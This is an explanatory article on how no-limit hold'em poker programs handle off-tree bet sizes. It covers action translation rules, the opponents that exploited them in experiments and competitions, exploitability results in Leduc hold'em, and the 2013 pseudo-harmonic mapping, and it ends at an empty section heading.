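# Unusual bet sizes in poker AI: action translation, how it was exploited, and real-time subgame solving

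## No-limit hold'em and the bets a program is trained on

In no-limit poker, a player may bet any number of chips, up to all they have left. A program cannot prepare a reply to every possible amount, so its designers train it on a short list of bet sizes, but its opponents can bet other amounts. For several years the usual solution was *action translation*, in which the program treated an unfamiliar bet as one of the sizes it had trained on and replied to that size. Researchers showed that an opponent could profit from this, and professional players did so in a match in 2015. Since 2017, the leading programs have relied on *subgame solving*, in which the program computes a new strategy during play for the part of the game the players have reached.

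The reduced list of sizes is the program's *action abstraction*. Game theorists draw a game as a tree with a branch for every possible move. The program's tree has branches only for the bet sizes on its list, so a legal bet of any other size is called an *off-tree bet*.

### The rules

Most of the research concerns heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Before the deal, one player puts a forced bet called the small blind into the pot, and the other puts in a big blind of twice the size. Each player then receives two private cards, and there is a round of betting. Three public cards come next (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the players show their cards, and the player who can make the better five-card hand from their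 two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot.

Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet, while no-limit hold'em lets a player bet any whole number of chips from a minimum (the big blind, or the size of the previous bet or raise in that round) up to the whole stack, which is an all-in bet. The standard form of the game for research comes from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where research groups have entered programs against one another since 2006. Since 2010 its no-limit event has used blinds of 50 and 100 chips, and both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. The first player to act can therefore fold, call, or raise to any amount between 200 and 20,000, which gives nearly 20,000 options for a single decision.

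### Pot odds and the price of a bluff

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the river and the opponent bets 50. A call costs 50 and can win 150, so the *pot odds* are 3 to 1. A player who calls four times and wins once gains 150 and loses 150, so calling is right for any hand with more than a 25% chance of being best. Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen (2008) work through the same half-pot bet in *A heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em poker player* and add that a bluff, which risks 50 to win 100, breaks even if the other player folds one time in three.

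The general rule takes one line. Set the pot at 1, let the bluff be x, and let the bluffer hold a hand that cannot win if the opponent calls. If the opponent calls with probability c, the bluffer wins the pot with probability 1 − c and loses x with probability c. The bluff breaks even when

(1 − c) − c·x = 0, that is, when c = 1/(1 + x).

The break-even calling frequency is 2/3 against a half-pot bet, 1/2 against a pot-sized bet, 1/3 against a bet of twice the pot, and 1/11 against a bet of ten times the pot. A defender who calls less often than this lets the opponent profitably bluff with every worthless hand. If the defender calls much more often, the opponent stops bluffing and bets only strong hands, which get paid too often.

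This formula is part of an exact solution to a miniature poker game. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) calls it the no-limit clairvoyance game and credits the original analysis to Ankenman and Chen. Each player antes half a chip, for a pot of 1. Player 1 is equally likely to receive a certain winner or a certain loser, knows which it is, and may bet anything up to a stack of n. Player 2 can only call or fold. In the solution, Player 1 bets the whole stack with every winner and with a share n/(1 + n) of the losers, and Player 2 calls a bet of x with probability 1/(1 + x).

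Pot odds also determine the share of bluffs. Player 2 pays x to win 1 + x, and is indifferent between calling and folding when there are x/(1 + x) bluffs for each genuine bet. With both sides balanced in this way, a bet of x earns Player 1 an average of x/(2(1 + x)) chips a hand. This amount grows with x, so Player 1 bets everything. The same small game is the basis of the pseudo-harmonic mapping, a translation rule from 2013 used in full-scale programs.

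### Equilibrium, exploitability and units

The two strategies described above form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who alternates seats and plays an equilibrium strategy in each cannot lose in expectation against anyone. However, an equilibrium strategy will often win less from a weak opponent than a strategy aimed at that opponent's mistakes.

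The *best response* to a fixed, known strategy is the strategy that wins the most against it. *Exploitability* measures how much more a strategy loses to its best response than an equilibrium strategy would. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, give the example of a player who calls every bet regardless of cards. The best response is to wait until all the public cards are out and then go all in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. This strategy goes all in on half the hands and wins three out of four of those bets, so with stacks of 200 big blinds it makes about 50 big blinds a hand.

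Competent players' win rates differ by much less than one big blind per hand, so researchers measure them in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). Poker players usually use big blinds per 100 hands, and 1 big blind per 100 hands is 10 mbb/h. A player who folds every hand at the first opportunity loses one big blind in one seat and half a big blind in the other, an average of 750 mbb/h. Any strategy that loses more than this to some opponent would do better against that opponent by folding every hand. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) cites two challenge matches of 15,000 hands each that indicate the size of a clear win between strong humans. Dong Kim beat Nick Frame by about 139 mbb/h, and Doug Polk beat Ben Sulsky by about 247 mbb/h.

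Luck can easily hide margins like these, so organisers reduce its effect with *duplicate scoring*, in which the same deal is played twice with the cards reversed. In Ganzfried's example, one human holds a pair of aces against the program's pair of kings and wins $5,000. A second human, in another room, holds the kings against the program's aces and loses $10,000. The first result alone would suggest that the human outplayed the program, but the humans lost $5,000 overall, which suggests the opposite. Two programs can swap seats and replay the deal. Duplicate scoring still leaves much of the noise. Lisý and Bowling combined it with a technique that averages over all the hands an opponent could have held, and together the two methods narrowed their confidence intervals by only about 20%.

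### How the classic program works

For about a decade, the leading no-limit programs used a method that *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) divides into three steps. The designers first replace the real game with a much smaller one that resembles it. They then compute an approximate equilibrium of the small game. During play, the program finds the situation in the small game that best matches the real one and follows the strategy computed for it.

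Two different operations shrink the game in the first step. *Card abstraction* puts similar hands into one bucket, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way. Some hands can be grouped without losing any strategic information. There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, for example, but only 169 that differ once suits are interchangeable. On the flop, *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts 1,286,792 strategically distinct combinations of private and public cards, and reducing that number further means grouping hands that differ. In *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron sorted these combinations into 64 buckets by how likely each hand was to win.

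Action abstraction removes moves from the game. In the model of the game used by Tartanian, a program that Gilpin and colleagues entered in the 2007 competition, a player facing no bet could check, bet half the pot, bet the pot or go all in. A player facing a bet could fold, call, raise by the size of the pot or go all in. The designers removed any bet, other than all-in, that would commit more than half a stack, and allowed at most three bets per round. The game that year had blinds of 1 and 2 chips and stacks of 1,000. The rules allowed 999 actions at the first decision, but the model kept only five: adding 0, 1, 3, 5 or 999 chips to the pot.

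The second step usually relies on *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a form of self-play. The computer starts with arbitrary strategies for both players and goes through the small game again and again. At each decision point it works out how much more each action would have earned than the current strategy did, and adds the difference to a running total for that action, its *regret*. In the notation of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the total for action a at decision point I after T passes is

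Rᵀ(I, a) = Σₜ [vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I)],

where v stands for expected winnings, weighted by how likely chance and the opponent's play are to lead to that point. On the next pass the program chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to it. Say that folding would have earned 0, calling 4 and raising 5, while the current strategy, which picks each a third of the time, earned 3. The regrets are −3, +1 and +2, so on the next pass the program calls one time in three and raises two times in three. The strategy on any single pass may be poor, but the average over all passes converges to an equilibrium in a two-player game of this kind.

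The result is a *blueprint*, a full strategy for the small game that the designers compute once, before play begins. Applying it to the real game is simple for cards, because every possible hand is already assigned to a bucket that the program can look up. Off-tree bets have no such assignment, so the program uses action translation to map them to bets in the small game.

### Why bet sizes have to go

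Researchers would have preferred to keep all the bets. For limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, Johanson counts about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ decision points (a decision point is everything a player can see when it is time to act). An exact solution with standard CFR would have needed 523 terabytes of memory, even after merging equivalent suits. That was more than ordinary hardware could provide in 2013, but not absurdly more, and in 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved the game using more than 900 years of processor time.

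No-limit hold'em with blinds of 50 and 100 and stacks of 20,000 has about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ decision points. The cards are the same as in limit hold'em, so the difference in size between the two games comes entirely from the betting. Based on Johanson's tables, the river has about 56 billion possible card combinations from one player's point of view and about 10¹⁵¹ betting sequences. Even a program that ignored its cards could not enumerate those sequences, so card abstraction alone cannot make the game small enough.

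The 2009 competition also used stacks of 200 big blinds, but the blinds were 1 and 2 chips and the stacks only 400, so comparing it with the 20,000-chip game further isolates the effect of bet sizes. The 2009 game had about 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ decision points. Dividing the same stack into fifty times as many chips multiplied that number by more than 10¹¹³, although the two versions are practically identical to a human player. Most of the extra decisions are near-copies of one another, and Johanson remarks that an agent with a 20,000-chip stack probably gains little by distinguishing a bet of 99 from a bet of 101. This is the strongest argument for action abstraction, but it gives much less support to a list of bet sizes with nothing between 5 chips and 999.

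### What an equilibrium of the small game leaves open

A blueprint that is an exact equilibrium of the small game is safe against any opponent confined to that game, but this guarantee does not cover its replies to bets that the game excludes.

The clairvoyance game is small enough to show this in full. Suppose the stack is 2 and the designers let Player 1 only check or bet 2. In the equilibrium of this reduced game, Player 2 calls the bet one time in three, and Player 1 earns an average of 1/3 of a chip per hand. Now suppose a real opponent bets 1, which the solution does not cover. If the program still calls one time in three, the opponent can bet 1 with every losing hand, take the pot two times out of three, and keep betting 2 with winning hands, which raises the opponent's average to 1/2 of a chip. If the program instead calls every bet of 1, the opponent can make that bet only with winning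 hands and again average 1/2. Ganzfried proves that the safe calling rates against a bet of 1 run from 1/2 to 2/3. The solution of the reduced game does not include this range because the reduced game has no bet of 1.

Designers had sensible reasons for leaving out some bet sizes. Gilpin and colleagues, for instance, omitted very small bets because they give the other player such good odds to call. That is a reason for a program not to make small bets, but its opponent may still make them, and a small bet is bad only if the player facing it responds well.

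Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh described the standard practice as playing the small game's strategy in the full game "with the hope" that it would be close to an equilibrium there too. Adding detail to the small game does not reliably help. Sandholm reports that a strategy from a finer abstraction can do worse in the real game than one from a coarser abstraction, essentially because the strategy is computed against an opponent who stays inside the model. He also reports that finer abstractions have tended to produce better programs in practice. The evidence for this comes from results against other programs, few of which tried to exploit gaps in the list of bet sizes, and from measured exploitability in limit hold'em, where off-tree bets cannot occur. It therefore tells us little about play against an opponent who chooses bet sizes to exploit those gaps.

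Such an opponent also makes grouping bets riskier than grouping cards. A program that puts two different hands in one bucket will misplay one of them somewhat, but chance determines when that hand comes up. Schnizlein and colleagues observe that an opponent who knew about the bucket would still find it hard to profit without also knowing how the program plays the hands in it. But the opponent chooses their own bet sizes. If the program gives the same reply to a large bet and a small one, the opponent can bet large with strong hands and small with bluffs, without knowing anything else about the program's strategy.

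This argument is about how easily an opponent can find and use a flaw, not how much the flaws lose in total. Lisý and Bowling measured how much competition programs could lose to an opponent with full access to their strategies, and attributed considerably more of the losses to card abstraction than to missing bet sizes. Human opponents don't have that access, but any of them can try an odd bet and watch what the program does.

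## Rounding to the nearest bet: the 2009 Alberta experiments

The simplest way to translate an off-tree bet is to round it to the nearest trained size, but the result depends on how the designers measure distance. At the first decision of a hand, the model that Gilpin and colleagues built for Tartanian had no raise between 5 chips and 999, which was all-in. In their example, an opponent puts in 500 chips. The difference between 500 and 5 is slightly smaller than the difference between 999 and 500, so the program would treat a huge raise as an ordinary one and call it with hands that are much too weak. They recommended comparing ratios instead. Because 500 is 100 times as large as 5, while 999 is only about twice as large as 500, the program would then treat the raise as all-in.

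Tartanian still used subtraction in the 2007 competition. One of its opponents, PokeMinn, often put in 144 chips before the flop. Tartanian treated this as a pot-sized raise and called, then folded when PokeMinn went all in. PokeMinn finished ninth out of ten programs, but it won about 42 big blinds a hand from Tartanian, which finished second. Schnizlein (2009) explains in *State Translation in No-Limit Poker* that this one result led him to study translation. He had helped to write PokeMinn, and he hints that its no-limit version was written the night before the deadline.

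Comparing ratios would have put PokeMinn's 144 chips on the all-in side. But this method still has a threshold, at about 71 chips, and an opponent who knows the threshold can bet just below it.

### Where the thresholds fall

At the University of Alberta, Schnizlein and colleagues wrote the ratio rule as a similarity score. For a real bet b and a trained bet b′, the score is the smaller of the two divided by the larger:

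S(b, b′) = b/b′ if b < b′, and b′/b otherwise.

The program responds as if the opponent had made the trained bet with the highest score. Any rule that always maps a given bet to the same trained size is called *hard translation*.

Their main test program had only four trained actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all in. Let p be the size of a pot bet and a the size of an all-in bet. A bet b between them is equally similar to both when

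p/b = b/a, which gives b² = p·a, or b = √(p·a).

The program treats anything below this threshold as a pot bet and anything above it as all-in. There is a similar threshold for small bets. A check puts in no chips, so a ratio makes no sense, and the researchers count it as a bet of 1. The threshold between a check and a pot bet is then √p. (The program can only turn a bet into a check in certain positions, because a call may end the betting round while a bet gives the other player another turn.)

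With $100 in the pot and $900 left to bet, the two thresholds are $10 and $300, and the program responds to every bet between them as if it were $100. The break-even calling frequency is 1/(1 + x), where x is the bet divided by the pot, which gives 91% for a $10 bet, 50% for a $100 bet and 25% for a $300 bet. An opponent can therefore bluff for $10 and bet $300 with strong hands, and the program will fold too often to the bluffs and call too often against the strong hands.

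### Inflating the pot

An opponent can win even more by using the thresholds twice in the same hand. The Alberta experiments used blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $1,000. Suppose nobody raises before the flop, so the pot is $4 and each player has $998 left. The threshold between a pot bet and all-in is √(4 × 998), or about $63.2. The opponent bets $63, nearly sixteen times the pot, and the program treats it as a bet of $4. If the program calls, the pot grows to $130, but in the program's model it is $12, because the model counts the bet and the call as $4 each.

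By the turn each player has $935 left, and the threshold is √(130 × 935), or about $348.6. The opponent bets $349, which counts as all-in. In the program's model, the opponent has bet $994 into a pot of $12. The break-even calling frequency for that bet is 12/1,006, or about 1%, compared with 130/479, or about 27%, for the real bet of $349 into $130.

These frequencies are only a benchmark. The formula assumes that a called bluff never wins, but with one card to come a weak hand can still improve. The program also takes its calling rate from its blueprint, not the formula. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the program will fold far too often. Each time it folds, it gives up the $65 it has put into the pot, only $6 of which is in its model.

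Poker researchers call this the *off-tree problem*. After translating a bet, the program has the wrong values for the pot and the chips committed, and the errors build up as the hand goes on. If the opponent then bets $348 on the turn instead of $349, the program treats that second bet as a pot bet too. If it calls, the real pot is $826, but the pot in its model is $36.

### What the exploits won

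No-limit hold'em was too large for the researchers to compute a best response to their program, so they built seven opponents to test it. Each opponent played ten million hands, with duplicate scoring, against a version of the program that used hard translation. The researchers then repeated the matches with a version that used the same blueprint but chose at random between the two nearest trained sizes.

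The opponent naïvePA plays the hand described above the same way regardless of its cards. It checks or calls until the flop, then folds if the program bets. If the program checks, naïvePA makes the largest bet that counts as a pot bet, and on the turn it makes the smallest bet that counts as all-in.

The opponent called +- uses the same blueprint as the program but changes the size of its bets. With the best quarter of its hands, it bets the largest amount that the program will treat as the intended size, and with all other hands it bets the smallest. Schnizlein chose a quarter because, if the program folds the worse half of its hands, a hand has to be in the top quarter to beat most of the hands that call. As a check, the opponent -+ does the reverse. The opponents +1-1 and -1+1 follow the same two patterns but change each bet by only one chip.

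The last two opponents play equilibrium strategies from models in which the middle bet is 75% or 125% of the pot instead of 100%. They are not designed to exploit translation.

The table gives each opponent's average winnings in dollars per hand.

| Opponent | Against hard translation | Against random translation |
|---|---|---|
| naïvePA | +27.01 | −5.66 |
| +- | +5.42 | +1.50 |
| -+ | −5.16 | −0.95 |
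| +1-1 | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| -1+1 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| 75% of the pot | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| 125% of the pot | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Always folding loses $1.50 a hand at these blinds. The program with hard translation lost 18 times as much, about 13,500 mbb/h, to naïvePA, an opponent that ignored its own cards.

+- won less, but with a more ordinary kind of play. When -+ reversed the pattern, it lost nearly as much as +- had won, which suggests that the profit came from matching the bet size to the hand and not simply from betting odd amounts. The two neutral opponents roughly broke even, which supports this, but their bets were close to the pot, so the program's model of the hand was never far wrong. Even the one-chip changes of +1-1 won about 75 mbb/h, roughly half the margin by which Dong Kim beat Nick Frame.

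The largest of these numbers depends on deep stacks and a very short list of bets. Schnizlein repeated the tests with stacks of 100 big blinds, the usual depth in human games, and a program that had also trained on bets of half the pot and ten times the pot. With hard translation, this program lost 517 mbb/h to naïvePA and 466 mbb/h to +-. Both losses are well above the margins between strong human players, but the loss to naïvePA is about 1/26 of what it was with $1,000 stacks.

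### Learning the threshold from play

These opponents knew exactly where the program's thresholds were. Schnizlein and colleagues argue that an opponent without this knowledge could learn within 100 hands how a program performs hard translation, and the thesis describes how to do this.

The method works because hard translation produces only two patterns of reply between any two neighbouring trained sizes. The program folds, calls and raises with one set of frequencies below the threshold and another above it. The learner tries different bets and counts the replies. For each possible threshold, it splits the counts at that threshold and calculates how likely the replies would be if the threshold were correct. It then chooses the next bet that it expects to identify the threshold fastest, and stops when one threshold has a probability of at least 99%.

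Schnizlein tested this against an Alberta program with five different thresholds, running 100 trials for each and letting the learner choose from 20 evenly spaced bets. The learner needed 67 to 115 hands on average, depending on the threshold, and picked the wrong threshold in at most 4% of trials. The claim of 100 hands is therefore about right as an average, though some trials took longer.

The tested thresholds lay between 10% and 90% of the way from a pot bet to all-in. In the $4 pot, the $63 threshold is only about 6% of the way up, so the experiment did not cover the case that naïvePA exploits. But an opponent who expects a program to use either the midpoint or the ratio rule only has to find out which, and this should take fewer hands. Competition matches ran for a thousand hands or more, which left plenty of time to profit from knowing the rule. Human players can also probe for these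 weaknesses, and in 2015 professionals exploited the action translation of a program called Claudico.

### Soft translation

The obvious remedy is to make the translation less predictable. Rubin and Watson, in *Successful Performance via Decision Generalisation in No Limit Texas Hold’em*, credit an earlier version of this idea to Rickard Andersson. He chose between trained sizes at random, with weights based on the absolute distance between bets. Gilpin and colleagues considered randomising this way but pointed out that their program would still treat the 500-chip raise as pot-sized about half the time.

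The Alberta group based the weights on ratios instead and called the method *soft translation*. If the real bet b lies between neighbouring trained bets b₁ and b₂, the weights are

w₁ = (b₁/b − b₁/b₂) / (1 − b₁/b₂) for the smaller bet, and

w₂ = (b/b₂ − b₁/b₂) / (1 − b₁/b₂) for the larger.

A trained bet has a weight of 1 when the opponent bets exactly that amount, and its neighbour then has a weight of 0. For bets between the two sizes, the weights do not add up to 1, so the program divides each by their sum to get a probability. In the $4 pot, the program treats an $8 bet as a pot bet 99% of the time, a $20 bet 92% of the time and a $200 bet 8% of the time. The two weights are equal at √(b₁·b₂), where the hard rule switches from one size to the other. The opponent can no longer gain much by betting a dollar more or less at that point.

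Randomising creates its own problem because the program retranslates all the betting in the hand each time it has to act. If it drew new random numbers each time, it might treat the same flop bet as pot-sized on the flop and as all-in on the turn. It would then use a part of the blueprint that its own earlier play should never have reached, where the strategy may be meaningless. The researchers avoided this by giving each hand an identification number and seeding the random number generator with it, so the same betting is always translated the same way within a hand but may be translated differently in another.

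With soft translation, naïvePA went from winning $27.01 a hand to losing $5.66. About half the time, the program treats the $63 flop bet as all-in and usually folds, so naïvePA wins only a tiny pot. About a quarter of the time, the trick works as before. In the remaining quarter, the program treats both bets as pot-sized and often calls the $349, which leaves naïvePA playing for more than $800 with a random hand.

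Against +-, the program still lost $1.50 a hand, the same as if it had folded every time. The calling benchmark suggests why. A player facing a $63 bet into a $4 pot should call about 6% of the time. Hard translation treats the bet as a pot-sized bet, for which the benchmark is 50%. Soft translation does so only half the time, which lowers the calling rate to about 25%. That is still about four times too high, so an opponent can keep making oversized bets with strong hands and get paid. The weights measure how similar two bets are, and the formulas don't tie them to how often a player should call. Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* later described the mappings of this period as heuristics without theoretical justification and proposed the pseudo-harmonic mapping instead.

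Soft translation also did slightly worse than hard translation against the opponent that bet 75% of the pot, although the difference of $0.06 a hand is barely larger than the noise.

### Correcting the pot

The result against naïvePA also depends on how the program tracks the pot. In the experiments above, the program compared each new bet with the real pot. Schnizlein tested another version that tries to correct the difference between the real pot and the pot in the program's model. After the $63 bet, the opponent has put in $59 more than the model records. This version adds the $59 to the opponent's next bet before translating it, and it adjusts its own bets to bring the real pot closer to the one in the model.

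This helped against +-, because repeated oversized bets no longer compounded. The winnings of +- against hard translation fell from 2,711 to 1,053 mbb/h. But the correction also let naïvePA make a much smaller second bet. With $59 already added, a turn bet of about $51 is enough to count as all-in, so naïvePA risks far less when the trick fails. Against soft translation with this correction, naïvePA won 5,696 mbb/h. Randomising the translation therefore did not make the program safe against an opponent that ignores its own cards, although this result occurred only when the program also compared bets with the real pot.

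Adding a trained bet size between the pot and all-in also helped. With hard translation and the corrected pot, adding a bet of ten times the pot cut naïvePA's winnings from 12,252 to 451 mbb/h and those of +- from 1,623 to 324 mbb/h, but made the model 68% larger. Schnizlein regarded this as a stopgap because wide gaps remained on either side of the new bet.

### Exact results in Leduc hold'em

These results come from particular opponents, and a cleverer one might have won more. To measure exploitability exactly, the researchers used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards in two suits and three ranks. Each player antes one chip and receives one private card. After a round of betting, one public card is dealt, followed by a final round of betting. A player whose card pairs the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. Each player had 12 chips.

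This game is small enough to solve without grouping any cards, so the programs' weaknesses came from missing bet sizes and from translation. The researchers trained eight programs, all of which could fold, call and go all in. They differed in whether they had also trained on bets of half the pot, the pot or twice the pot. The table shows how many chips per hand a best response wins from each program, with the opponent in the first or second seat.

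| Trained bets besides all-in | Hard, first seat | Soft, first seat | Hard, second seat | Soft, second seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, pot, double | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Pot, double | 1.18 | 0.84 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Half, pot | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Half, double | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Half | 0.86 | 0.36 | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| Pot | 1.44 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Double | 0.84 | 0.51 | 1.39 | 1.13 |
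| None | 1.19 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 0.88 |

Soft translation reduced the loss in every row and in both seats. Averaged over the seats, the reduction ranged from 19% to 49%. Always folding loses one chip a hand in this game. On average, the four programs without a half-pot bet all lost more than that under hard translation and less under soft translation, though the program with pot and double-pot bets still lost 0.98 chips a hand.

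The choice of trained bets mattered at least as much as the translation rule. Three of the four programs with a half-pot bet were less exploitable with hard translation than any program without that bet was with soft translation. But adding bet sizes did not always help. With soft translation, the program whose only bet was all-in lost an average of 0.74 chips a hand, while the one also trained on pot and double-pot bets lost 0.98. This fits the earlier warning that a more detailed model can produce a worse strategy in the real game.

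Correcting the pot also reduced exploitability in most cases. For the program with only pot and all-in bets, it cut the average loss under hard translation from 1.24 to 0.88 chips, slightly below the 0.93 lost with soft translation alone. Combining soft translation with the pot correction reduced the loss to 0.75. With the pot corrected, soft translation did better than hard translation with one small exception: in one seat, the program with double-pot and all-in bets lost 0.63 chips with soft translation and 0.61 with hard.

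The thesis also shows how tests against chosen opponents can mislead. Schnizlein tried a variant of soft translation that removes any action the blueprint would almost never take under one of the two readings of a bet. For example, if a player should never fold to a pot bet, the program does not fold to a bet that might count as one. In the $1,000-stack game, this variant beat naïvePA by 12,530 mbb/h, compared with 2,753 mbb/h for ordinary soft translation in the same set of tests. But in Leduc hold'em, the version with half-pot and all-in bets lost an average of 2.15 chips a hand to a best response, more than twice as much as the same program with hard translation.

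### What the competitions revealed

A program with this weakness could still do well in competition. Alberta's Hyperborean, the 2008 winner, used hard translation and beat the runner-up by $0.22 a hand, while +- won about 25 times that much in the experiments. The comparison overstates Hyperborean's vulnerability, because it had also trained on the ten-times-pot bet.

The rankings could hide the problem even when an opponent happened to exploit it. In 2007, the organisers eliminated the program with the lowest winnings, recalculated everyone's results without it and repeated the process. Tartanian's enormous loss to PokeMinn stopped counting once PokeMinn was eliminated, and Tartanian took second place even though the flaw was visible in individual match results.

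In 2009, with stacks of 200 big blinds, the Alberta group entered a program designed to exploit translation. It began each match by trying different bet sizes and recording the replies, then used the methods of naïvePA or +- if it predicted a profit. It won 2,120 and 3,530 mbb/h from that year's two Tartanian entries, several times what they would have lost by always folding. Alberta's other entry used soft translation and beat the exploiting program by 60 mbb/h. Soft translation may not be the only reason it won, since this entry had also trained on six bet sizes, including all-in.

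Other designers soon adopted the Alberta formulas. SartreNL, which Rubin and Watson built to imitate expert play from recorded hands, came second in one of the no-limit events in 2010. It used hard translation to process the recordings, because no opponent could exploit it there and the designers wanted the same data to always give the same result. During matches, it used soft translation.

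## The pseudo-harmonic mapping of 2013

The 2009 soft rule weights two trained bets by how similar they are to the real one. In 2013, Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed another soft translation rule, the *pseudo-harmonic mapping*, with weights based on how often a player should call. Its probabilities come from the solution of the clairvoyance game. Claudico used the mapping in 2015, and the six-player program Pluribus used it in 2019.

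### Deriving the rule

In that game, a player facing a bet of x times the pot calls at the break-even rate, 1/(1 + x).

Suppose a program has trained on two neighbouring sizes, A and B, both measured as fractions of the pot, and an opponent bets an amount x between them. The program treats the bet as A with probability f and as B with probability 1 − f. If its blueprint calls each trained size at the break-even rate, it will call the real bet at the correct rate when

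f/(1 + A) + (1 − f)/(1 + B) = 1/(1 + x).

Subtracting 1/(1 + B) from both sides gives

f·(B − A)/((1 + A)(1 + B)) = (B − x)/((1 + x)(1 + B)),

and solving for f gives the mapping:

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

In Ganzfried's example, an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest trained actions are a check and a quarter-pot bet. Here A = 0, B = 0.25 and x = 0.2, so the program treats the bet as a check one time in six. The formula needs no special convention for a check, but the 2009 rule has to count a check as a bet of one chip. In this example, the 2009 rule would treat the bet as a check only about one time in 400.

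The two trained sizes are equally likely when f = 1/2, which happens at

x = (A + B + 2AB)/(A + B + 2).

At the even-odds point, 1 + x is the harmonic mean of 1 + A and 1 + B, which presumably explains the name. The 2009 rule has this point at the geometric mean of A and B, √(AB), and a rule based on the distance between bets has it halfway between A and B.

When the trained sizes are close together, the three rules produce nearly the same calling frequency. If the opponent bets 75% of the pot and the trained sizes are half the pot and the full pot, the chance of treating the bet as the smaller size is 50% with distance weights, 40% with the 2009 rule and about 43% (3/7) with the pseudo-harmonic mapping. The program calls 58.3%, 56.7% and 57.1% of the time, respectively. Only the last figure is exactly right, but the opponent can gain very little from the errors in the other two. On average,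 a bluff loses about 2% of the pot against distance weights and wins less than 1% against the 2009 rule.

### Wide gaps

The choice of rule matters much more in the deep-stacked game from the Alberta experiments, where the pot is $4, each player has $998 left, and the program has no trained bet size between a pot bet and all-in. The table shows the probability that each rule treats a bet as pot-sized.

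| Real bet | Distance weights | 2009 soft rule | Pseudo-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | over 99% | 99% | 66% |
| $20 | 98% | 92% | 33% |
| $63 | 94% | 50% | 11% |
| $200 | 80% | 8% | 3% |

The even-odds point is $501 with distance weights, about $63 with the 2009 rule and about $12 with the pseudo-harmonic mapping. With deeper stacks, the first two points would rise without limit, but the third can never exceed three times the pot, because the formula for the even-odds point approaches 1 + 2A as B grows. A bet of several times the pot should therefore be called about as often as an all-in bet, even when it is much smaller in chips.

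If the blueprint calls at the break-even rates, the program calls the $63 bet about 47% of the time with the distance rule, 25% with the 2009 rule and 6% with the pseudo-harmonic mapping. An opponent who makes this bet with a certain winner gains an average of about $30, $16 and $3.76, respectively. The distance rule does worst against a bet of about half the stack. With that rule, the program calls a $499 bet a quarter of the time, which is worth about $126 to the opponent in a pot that started at $4.

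If the opponent calls at the correct rate, a player with a hand that is certain to win gains x/(1 + x) pots on average from a bet of x pots, which is always less than one pot. Soft translation still lost $1.50 a hand to the Alberta opponent that made oversized bets with its strong hands. These calculations suggest how the 2013 rule would have reduced that loss.

### Axioms

Ganzfried and Sandholm also judged the rules by axioms, properties that any reasonable translation rule should have, and found that most earlier rules violated at least one. In 2015, Ganzfried specifically mentioned one of these properties, that the mapping is *Lipschitz continuous* in A and B. This means a small change in a trained size can change the probabilities only slightly. It matters because designers pick the sizes partly by guesswork, and a program's play shouldn't depend heavily on whether they picked 50% or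 51% of the pot.

Three simpler conditions are just as natural. When the opponent bets a trained size, the program should treat the bet as exactly that size, so f(A) = 1 and f(B) = 0. As the bet grows from A to B, the probability of treating it as A should never rise: if x < y, then f(x) ≥ f(y). And the units should not matter. If P is the pot and k is any positive number, multiplying every amount by k should leave the result unchanged:

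f(kx; kA, kB, kP) = f(x; A, B, P).

In the same notation, continuity requires a constant K such that |f(x; A, B) − f(x; A′, B)| ≤ K·|A − A′|, and likewise for B. The condition assumes some minimum gap between A and B, because f must fall from 1 to 0 as x goes from A to B, and no rule can satisfy the condition if the gap can be arbitrarily small.

The table applies these conditions to the earlier rules.

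| Rule | Trained sizes unchanged | Never rises with the bet | Independent of units | Continuous in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round to nearest by difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Round to nearest by ratio | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Distance weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2009 soft rule | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pseudo-harmonic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two rounding rules fail the last condition because a small change in a trained size moves the threshold, and a bet near the threshold is then mapped to the other trained size. The ratio-based rules depend on units because they count a check as one chip. In a pot of 100 chips, the threshold between a check and a pot bet is 10 chips, or 10% of the pot. If the players use chips worth a hundredth as much, the same pot holds 10,000 chips and the threshold is 100 chips, or 1% of the pot.

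The 2009 soft rule fails the continuity condition when the smaller trained size, A, is close to zero. Suppose the larger size, B, is a pot bet and the opponent bets 10% of the pot. The rule treats the bet as A 50% of the time if A is 1% of the pot, but only 8% of the time if A is 0.1%. With the pseudo-harmonic mapping, the same change in A lowers the probability only from 83% to 82%.

Distance weights satisfy all four axioms, yet a player using them still calls a $499 bet into a $4 pot a quarter of the time. The axioms can rule out badly behaved formulas, but the 2013 rule's low exploitability in the clairvoyance game comes from the calling frequencies.

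### Tests against other rules and programs

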